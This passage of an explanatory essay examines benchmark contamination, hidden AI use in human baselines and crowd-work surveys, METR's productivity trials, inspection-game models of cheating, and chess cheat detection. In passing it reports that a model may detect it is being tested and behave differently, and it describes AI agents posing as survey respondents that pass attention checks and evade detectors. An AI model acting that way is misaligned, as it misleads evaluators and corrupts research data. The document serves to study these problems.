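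The evaluators also run the same downloadable model every quarter on their own computers. Its weights never change, so it can't have learned the new tasks. If its score rises from 40% to 55%, the new batch is probably easier, and the evaluators shouldn't credit other models' gains to better programming ability. At the end of the quarter, they publish the batch so outsiders can check it for errors, and they never use it for rankings again.

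The other designs fit this purpose less well. Cached values don't suit commercial models or tasks with many steps. Unsolved problems would test research more than routine maintenance. Altering old tasks with a program would take less work than collecting new ones, but the organisers would have to check again that each altered task was fair.

Commercial developers receive the task descriptions and code when their models are tested, so a second model from the same company could still have trained on them before the quarter ends. A contract can forbid this, but that again relies on developers following a rule. The organisers could reduce the risk by reserving 25% of the tasks for models released late in the quarter, though with 100 tasks the margin of error on those scores would be at least 10 points.

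Developers can also train on the published batches to get better at this style of task, a form of benchmaxxing that needs no leaked questions. Replacing some of the codebases every quarter limits the benefit. An engineer who secretly has an AI write the descriptions and tests may give that model an advantage. The second engineer will miss a few faulty tests. If the best models come to solve 95% of the tasks, the organisers will need harder ones, even if they have kept the current ones secret.

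Fresh questions also don't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than in ordinary use.

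## How does hidden AI use spoil the human side of a comparison?

Claiming that a model matches people requires a correct human baseline, meaning people's score on the same tasks. If some of those people secretly used AI, the baseline partly measures AI, even if no model has ever seen the questions. Experiments on whether AI makes people more productive have the same weakness, because their control group must work without it.

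### What a few secret users do to the numbers

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 70 minutes with it. An experiment gives one group AI and forbids it to a control group, but a third of the control group use it anyway. The control group then averages 90 minutes, so AI seems to save 20 minutes instead of 30. In general:

measured effect = (*u* − *h*) × true effect

Here *u* is the share of the AI group who actually use AI, and *h* is the share of the control group who do. The smaller effect is also harder to detect. Finding a difference of 20 minutes as reliably as one of 30 takes 2.25 times as many people. If AI slows people down, hidden use also shrinks the measured slowdown, so it can conceal harm as well as benefit.

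When participants secretly use AI, the human baseline moves towards the AI-alone score. Suppose people average 60 on a test without AI, but 30% of them hand in the work of a chatbot that scores 90. The baseline rises to 69. A new model that scores 75 is 15 points better than unaided people, but it appears to be only 6 points better. If half the people use the chatbot, the new model appears to tie with them.

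AI help can distort human scores even when it isn't hidden. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that the people who set the human scores on one group of research tasks had access to AI tools, so those scores may be too high.

### Summaries by crowd workers

Researchers often recruit people through crowd-work websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks at home for small payments. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector for this task on human summaries from a 2019 study and summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 33% to 46% of the new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The margins of error are wide because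 there were only 46 summaries. The task was also tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is a poor guide to other work.

The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 Prolific workers used AI on the same task. To try to prevent this, they then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined different instructions with obstacles to copying the text into a chatbot. The table shows the estimated share of workers who used AI in each version.

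| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged over the other conditions in the table, telling workers not to use AI lowered estimated AI use by about 6 percentage points, and either obstacle lowered it by 7 or 8. Asking workers to use their own words made no clear difference. Combining the instruction not to use AI with an obstacle cut AI use by almost half, to about one summary in six. That instruction also warned workers that the researchers would be monitoring them, so fear of detection may explain part of its effect.

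Prevention lowered the quality of the summaries. Among those classified as human, summaries by workers told not to use AI kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's essential terms. Perhaps some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote poor summaries themselves. Disabling copying also removes a useful clue, since pasted text is among the best signs of AI use. Asking people afterwards is no substitute, because only 11 of the 31 workers identified as AI users by the strongest evidence admitted it.

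### How common is it now?

Later estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for copied and pasted text in a survey about drones and privacy and asked people whether they had used AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from three studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closer to observing AI use directly by matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers against those workers' 712,930 submissions on Prolific.

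| Study | Platform and date | Task | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Privacy survey | 8% |
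| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Privacy survey | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | All kinds | 1% |

The 1% figure is the best estimate of hidden AI use in ordinary research on Prolific, and it did not rise over three years. But it covers only ChatGPT, and three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Even if counting those services tripled the figure, hidden use would shrink a typical measured effect by only about 3%. However, a low average over 127,000 studies is weak evidence that hidden use is also low in a task that invites it, such as summarising.

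Reports of a much bigger problem sometimes confuse the share of workers who have ever used AI with the share of submissions that involved it. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 68% figure is also less certain than the 1% figure. These workers averaged about 1,700 submissions each, so if the labelling software wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand, most workers would look like AI users.

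Workers were paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions in which the study's instructions had clearly forbidden AI and the researcher had made a payment decision.

Even moderate AI use matters when AI is much better than people at the task. The participants flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If 9% of a sample gain that much, the human baseline rises by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the same study's simulated experiments, this level of undetected cheating could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the necessary sample size by up to 30%.

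Disabling copying and pasting did little to improve the data from Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants there still used AI, a figure that isn't comparable with the earlier 84% because they could no longer count pasted text. And 29% of the responses were nearly worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, which makes them little better than chatbot answers as a human baseline.

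### Surveys that nobody fills in

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that took on an invented person's age, income and education and kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the usual attention checks, simple questions meant to catch careless people and crude bots. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

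Westwood's paper showed what was possible but did not measure how often it happened. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over many studies. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection is still sound, and later measurements mostly support it.

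Prolific itself funded one of those measurements. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were worse than those of real chatbots, so they probably came from older, cruder bots. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them its detection tool.

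Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence because they first tested people in person. They gave 211 people 12 tests for AI agents, then dropped the tests that many humans failed or that agents easily passed. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five remaining tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. If every agent fails and 2.4% of humans do, agents make up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample. Both estimates may be too high, since people who paste text can also fail. The Prolific result was also not significantly different from the in-person result.

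An expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that escaped detection every time. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, but that loss protects surveys only until agents get cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues also found that flagged responses shifted a human baseline. When they asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people seen in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

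A polite request not to use AI may work better on AI agents than on people. When Xu and Malkin tested a survey that asked for answers without AI, Claude's browser agent refused in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed the survey in only 7 of 30.

### When the control group won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens.

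Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Hidden AI use in the group of tasks done without AI can't explain this, because it would have moved the result towards zero. The developers judged AI's effect on their time to be about 40 percentage points more favourable than it was.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, newer AI tools and lower pay of $50 an hour. The ten developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). But in February 2026 METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal and said it was changing the design. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some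 tasks for the same reason. The lower pay probably contributed.

Withholding tasks from a trial can distort the result even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the measured saving falls to 22.5%. If the developer withholds all of them, it falls to 10%. The comparison is fair for the tasks in the trial, but AI saves less time on those tasks, on average, than on the full set.

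Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the control group loses its longest times and looks faster than it was.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. But developers choose tasks by how much they *expect* AI to help, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that those expectations are now somewhat informative. AI saved an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, compared with 6% overall. So the trial probably did miss some of the speedup, but nobody can tell how much because the missing tasks were never part of it.

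### Protecting the comparison

Watching people work is the most reliable way to get a human baseline, as it is for exams. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, but warn that these need far more staff. People may also behave differently when observed. Xu and Malkin found that participants at home often browsed other websites, but saw none of this in a pilot study with students in a room. People who can come to a laboratory on a weekday may not resemble the population the researcher wants to describe.

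A controlled environment is cheaper per person. The researcher sets the same tasks for everyone on a computer that blocks AI, so nobody can withhold tasks they would hate to do without it. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) gave developers one fixed programming task, which took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. But the result depends on which tasks the researcher picks. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), AI cut the time by 27% on one task and 32% on another, but by 20% on average over all three, so it probably saved almost nothing on the third. Tasks that someone new to the code can finish in two hours also differ from work on a project the developer has known for five years.

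Baselines collected before capable AI existed are certain to be human, which is why Veselovsky and colleagues trained their detector on old summaries. But these baselines can't cover new kinds of task, and people's skills and tools have changed since. If the old questions and answers are public, the model may also have trained on them, which would contaminate its score.

Researchers who run new trials must also choose whether to randomise tasks or people. METR randomised tasks. This design needs fewer participants because it compares each developer with themselves, but it lets developers withhold tasks. Assigning each person to work either always or never with AI reduces that problem, but according to METR it makes recruitment harder, because some people must give up AI entirely, and it detects effects less reliably. Higher pay for a shorter trial could help with both designs, though the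 pay needed will rise as working without AI becomes more laborious.

Asking people how much AI helps them requires no control group. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Given the 40-point error in the first trial, this is weak evidence of their real speed.

A researcher can also randomise access without forbidding anything, for example by giving half the participants a free subscription and training. The researcher then has to measure how many people in each group use AI. If 90% use it in the group with the subscription and 60% in the other, a true saving of 30 minutes appears as a difference of only 9 minutes between the groups. Dividing 9 by 0.3 recovers the 30 minutes, provided the offer affects the work only by changing who uses AI. The result applies to the people whom the offer persuaded to use AI, who may benefit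 less than those who already pay for it themselves. The trial also needs about 11 times as many participants as one with perfect compliance, and it can't measure AI's effect once everyone in both groups uses it.

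## When does changing the task beat policing the person or model?

Policing and redesign both cost money, and both lead to mistakes. Which is better depends on how people react to the risk of being caught and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Two simple models help compare them, using illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A real decision would need its own numbers.

### Do harsher penalties reduce cheating?

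A university that catches few cheats might try punishing them more severely. *Crime and punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968), treated the chance of detection and the size of the punishment as things the public can choose. In Spengler's summary of Becker's result, the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with minimal effort on detection, because a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of being caught.

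Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that the risk of being caught speeding differs from the risk of being rained on. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but police decide where to patrol partly by where they expect people to speed, so the chance of being caught changes when people's behaviour changes. Game theorists study this situation as the inspection game.

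Suppose a student decides whether to cheat and a teacher decides whether to check, and neither knows the other's choice. A check always reveals cheating.

| | Teacher checks | Teacher doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Student cheats | Student −9, teacher −1 | Student +1, teacher −5 |
| Student is honest | Student 0, teacher −1 | Student 0, teacher 0 |

Suppose a student who cheats gains 1 if the teacher doesn't check and loses 9 if the teacher does. The teacher loses 1 by checking, and catching a cheat is worth 5 more to the teacher than missing one. If teachers always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would be a waste of time, but if they never checked, everyone would cheat and checking would be worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, students sometimes cheat and teachers sometimes check, at rates where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

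If teachers check a share *y* of the work, a student who cheats gets (1 − *y*) − 9*y* on average. When *y* is 10%, this is zero, the same as for honesty. If a share *x* of students cheat, a teacher loses 1 by checking and 5*x* on average by not checking. The two losses are equal when *x* is 20%. So teachers check 10% of the work and 20% of students cheat.

Now suppose the university raises the penalty, so that being caught costs 99. Teachers need to check only 1% of the work to make cheating unattractive, so they check less. But 20% of students still cheat, because that figure depends only on the teacher's costs and benefits. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general formulas:

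cheating rate = *k*/*r*, checking rate = *g*/*p*

Here *k* is the cost of a check, *r* is the value of catching a cheat, *g* is the gain from cheating, and *p* is the total a cheat loses if caught, including *g*. The value of *p* is first 10, then 100.

Making checks easier does reduce cheating. If a check takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 1, the cheating rate falls to 10%. By the same logic, a university that makes each accusation laborious, as Serrano found at Brown, encourages cheating even if its penalties are severe.

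Less reliable checks increase cheating. If teachers catch only half of the cheating in the work they check, the equilibrium cheating rate doubles to 40%. If they catch less than a fifth, checking is never worth their time and students are always better off cheating. Better software for disguising AI text can therefore increase cheating even among students who never use it, because their teachers stop checking.

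Under the formulas, a partial redesign also reduces checking but not cheating. If a new assignment halves what a student can gain from AI, teachers check about 5% of the work instead of 10%, and 20% of students still cheat. Cheating stops without checks only if students gain nothing from AI.

### When the result fails

In the model, everyone plays once, has the same payoffs and calculates correctly. Real students differ, and many would never cheat. Suppose only 10% would consider it. Checking a student lowers the teacher's payoff by 1 but prevents an average loss of at most 0.5, so teachers never check and all of the 10% cheat. A bigger penalty doesn't help here either.

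Bianco and Ordeshook soon challenged Tsebelis in a published exchange. Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, and Ordeshook argued that it needs more than two players, while Tsebelis defended the original analysis. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result holds only if players choose from a limited set of separate options, such as cheating or not cheating, and payoffs change by fairly small amounts. It also fails if the policy-maker moves first.

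That last exception is the most useful one for a university. Suppose it announces that a lottery will select 11% of essays for a check, and students believe it. The average payoff from cheating is now 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10, so students are better off not cheating. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that an inspector who can commit in this way gets full compliance with essentially the same checking rate as before. The university's average loss per student is 0.11, all from checks, compared with 1 from checks and missed cheating in the original game. Becker's reasoning therefore works for a university that can commit, because a harsher penalty now reduces the number of checks it needs. With a penalty of 99, the lottery has to select only slightly more than 1% of essays.

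The hard part is continuing to check once nobody cheats, because a busy teacher who keeps finding nothing will be tempted to skip the next check. Someone other than the teacher should run the lottery, and students should be able to see that the checks happen.

Real people may also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) concluded from laboratory experiments that punishment deters crime because people don't fully work out how inspectors will react to the penalties. Ishikawa and Fontanari reached a similar conclusion by simulating populations in which people copy others who are doing better. Crime tended to die out when penalties were either very large or barely larger than the gain, and was most likely to take over in between. But nobody in their simulation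 tries a strategy that has died out, so crime always ends up either universal or extinct. This makes the simulation a poor guide to a university, where new students arrive every year, and the experiments are a better reason to think penalties have some effect.

### What each approach costs

In the inspection game, checks never accuse an innocent person, but detectors sometimes do. In an experiment reported in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2025) varied how severely officers were reprimanded for punishing innocent people. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments without changing the amount of crime. This is encouraging for universities that want their staff to be more careful, but someone still has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable.

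The second model puts a price on them. Let *b* be the share of submissions with forbidden AI help, *α* the false positive rate and *m* the share of AI work the detector misses. If screening costs *c* per submission, a false accusation costs *F* and a miss costs *D*, then:

policing cost per submission = *c* + (1 − *b*)*αF* + *bmD*

Suppose 20% of submissions contain AI help, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of submissions without it and misses 30% of those with it. Screening a submission costs 1, a false accusation 5,000 and a miss 200. Policing then costs an average of 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 per submission, mostly because of the AI work that the detector misses.

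Redesigning the task costs 20,000 once, for writing new questions and training staff, and then 15 per submission for supervision and marking. This is 2 less per submission than policing, so the redesign pays for itself after 10,000 submissions. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, policing costs 53 per submission and the redesign pays for itself after about 530 submissions. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

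| Changed assumption | Policing, per submission | Redesign is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00 | 10,000 submissions |
| False positive rate of 1% | 53.00 | about 530 |
| 5% of submissions contain AI help | 8.75 | never |
| 50% of submissions contain AI help | 33.50 | about 1,080 |
| A false accusation costs 1,000 | 13.80 | never |
| A false accusation costs 20,000 | 29.00 | about 1,430 |
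| The detector misses 90% of AI work | 41.00 | about 770 |

If less than about 16% of submissions contain AI help, policing with the good detector costs less than redesigning the task at any scale. There is no such threshold for the bad detector, because false accusations alone cost more than the redesign even when nearly everyone is honest.

The estimated loss from a false accusation depends on whose losses are counted. A university that counts only its own staff time may put it at 500, while the student may lose a year or a career. An institution that leaves out the student's losses will underestimate the harm policing can do.

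As AI improves, a detector can miss more AI work and so cost more, as in the last row, but a redesigned task can also stop working. With 1,000 submissions a year, the redesign in the first row needs ten years to pay for itself, while the second version of Anthropic's take-home test lasted several months. Unlike supervision, a redesign that relies on AI being bad at the task is therefore a risky investment unless it saves a lot on each submission.

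A redesign can also lose information about what the task is meant to measure, as when a short exam replaces a month-long project. If that information is worth more than 2 per submission, the redesign in the first row is never worthwhile. With a 1% false positive rate, that threshold rises to 38. An examiner who mainly wants to assess how people handle long projects therefore has good reason to accept an imperfect detector, provided it rarely accuses innocent people.

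The model leaves out the cost of hearings for the 14% of submissions that the detector correctly flags. If each hearing costs 50, policing costs 24 per submission and the break-even point falls to about 2,200. The model also leaves out deterrence, which may favor policing. If screening halves the share of submissions with AI help to 10%, policing costs 11.50 per submission without the hearings, and the redesign is never cheaper. Finally, the model assumes that nobody cheats on the redesigned task, which is too optimistic if some students wear camera glasses.

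For benchmarks, the same factors carry very different weights. False flags do little harm, but misses are common, and penalties can't deter a developer who doesn't know that the test questions are in the training data. A miss can also do a lot of harm, because one benchmark can mislead everyone who uses its leaderboard. Redesign is therefore usually the better choice when models' scores are close, although the makers of a live benchmark have to keep paying for new questions.

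### Where policing works best: chess

Detection is most reliable when each person leaves a lot of evidence. Players in ordinary chess tournaments make hundreds of moves, and engines can evaluate every one. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a statistical method by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan that compares a player's moves with those an honest player of the same strength would probably make.

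An engine first evaluates the possible moves in each position. The model then uses these values and the player's rating, a number based on past results, to give every legal move a probability. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe the main statistic:

*z* = (*M* − Σ*rᵢ*) / √(Σ*rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*))

*M* is the number of times the player chose the engine's top move, and *rᵢ* is the probability that an honest player with the same rating would choose it in position *i*. The numerator is the number of matches beyond those expected from an honest player, and the denominator is how much that number normally varies by chance.

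According to *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025), an article for tournament officials, a player rated around 2100 matches the engine on about 50 of every 100 moves. The expected share rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400, an ordinary club player, to 61% at 2800, among the world's best. A single game is therefore weak evidence of engine use. Suppose a player who should match 50% of the time uses an engine and matches 60%. After 100 moves, that result is two standard deviations above expectation (*z* = 2), which about one honest player in 43 would reach by luck. After 625 moves, it is five standard deviations above (*z* = 5), which one in 3.5 million would reach. Collecting 625 moves takes about 21 games, at 30 usable moves a game.

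For the same reason, a large collection of texts is easier to classify than one essay. Detection is also easier in chess because Regan trained the model on a decade of games by players at every level, and a player's rating predicts how well they should play. A teacher rarely has anything comparable for a student.

Even in chess, Regan doesn't treat every unusual score as proof of cheating. Results from a quick screening test can be ready within an hour of the games, but they only identify players worth watching. The full test takes hours per game and most commonly clears the player, often because the best moves were unusually obvious. Regan suggests that a *z* of 2.5 is strong evidence if there are other grounds for suspicion, and that statistics alone could justify a verdict only at around 5.

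The threshold is so high because few players cheat. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 online. The next table shows how many of the players above a threshold would be cheats, using rates of 1 in 10,000 in person and 1 in 50 online. It assumes that every cheat reaches the threshold, so the true shares would be lower.

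| Threshold | Honest players who reach it | Cheats among flagged players, in person | Cheats among flagged players, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* = 3 | 1 in 740 | 7% | 94% |
| *z* = 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 76% | 99.8% |
| *z* = 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The number of players matters too. Regan estimates that FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. If all those players were honest, about three a year would still reach a *z* of 4 by luck, but only one every 35 years would reach 5.

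People are much worse at spotting cheats. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, secretly gave some players engine moves in a small tournament, and 69% of the players' accusations afterwards were correct. The best predictor of an accusation was how badly the accuser had played. In a larger test, more than 4,000 people judged seven games each and were right about 54% of the time, as Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*.

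The statistical method still misses cheaters who use an engine sparingly. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) found that in games between engines, even one or two assisted moves can strongly improve a player's results.

Turk and Polson also point out that the *z*-score ignores the order of the moves, so it can't show whether someone becomes more accurate just when the position gets difficult. They add that testing a player again after every game increases the chance of a false alarm. They propose a running score that starts at 1. After each game, the score rises if the game looks unusual for an honest player and falls if it looks ordinary. A game in the most suspicious 1% multiplies it by about 4.5, while a perfectly typical game multiplies it by 0.64. The rule flags a player whose score reaches 100. Because the multiplier averages at most 1 for honest players, each has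 at most a 1% chance of being flagged, no matter how many games they play.

In the simulations, the rule flagged none of 400 honest players over up to 60 games. It flagged 98% of players who got a lot of help, typically after 14 games, and 46% of those who got a moderate amount, but almost none who got only a little. The simulated cheats showed exactly the pattern the method looks for, so real ones could be harder to catch. A running score could also suit a university that screens every essay, where false alarms would otherwise add up over a degree.

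A university would have trouble copying the rest of Regan's method, because students are supposed to improve. An essay that is much better than a student's earlier work may mean only that the teaching succeeded. Chess had the same problem during the pandemic, when young players got better but their official ratings didn't change. Regan had to estimate how much they had improved so that their progress wouldn't look like cheating.

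A false accusation can also be expensive. After a report alleged that grandmaster Hans Niemann had cheated in more than a hundred online games, he sued Magnus Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for $100 million. According to Time, the report and the lawsuit both cited Regan's analysis as support for their claims.

### Combining the two

Institutions can use a detector to decide whom to question, then base the verdict on a supervised conversation, much as Regan separates screening from the full test. Suppose a conversation costs 40, exposes every cheat and wrongly fails 1% of honest students. With the bad detector, which has a false positive rate of 1%, about 15% of students attend one. The total cost is about 19 per submission, compared with 53 when each flag leads directly to an accusation. Nearly all the savings come from clearing honest students before anyone accuses them.

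This scheme still misses everyone whose AI text escapes the detector. A lottery avoids this problem because disguising the text doesn't change a student's chance of being questioned. If the university questions a random 11% of students and this deters all cheating, the cost is about 10 per submission, less than either screening or redesign. If 20% cheat anyway, the cost is about 44, because the university never questions most of them. The lottery beats the good detector only if it brings cheating below about 4%.

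Whether it would do so is uncertain. The inspection game predicts complete success, but it assumes that students know the odds and believe them. Trials with real students seem to be lacking, and the closest evidence comes from road traffic. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that short, intense periods of enforcement can be part of the best strategy for police, and supports the theory with Belgian speeding data.

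Similar reasoning could help a university that can check only 5% of its essays. In the example, cheating is still worth the risk at that rate, so spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. The university could instead draw 40% of its assignments at random, announce them before students start writing, and check 12.5% of the essays for each. Cheating would no longer be worth the risk on those assignments, though it would be on the others. Real students aren't all deterred by the same rate of checking. Some would be deterred at 5%, so concentrating the checks would help less than the example suggests.

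Random checks are useful even if they deter nobody, because they can measure how common cheating is. A detector's flags can't do that unless someone knows how much cheating it misses. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen students can't explain their own work in a supervised conversation, the estimated rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In the cost model, policing with a good detector is cheaper when the rate is below 16%. That threshold is within the margin of error, so this sample would be too small to settle the choice, although a result of 5% or 50% would settle it.
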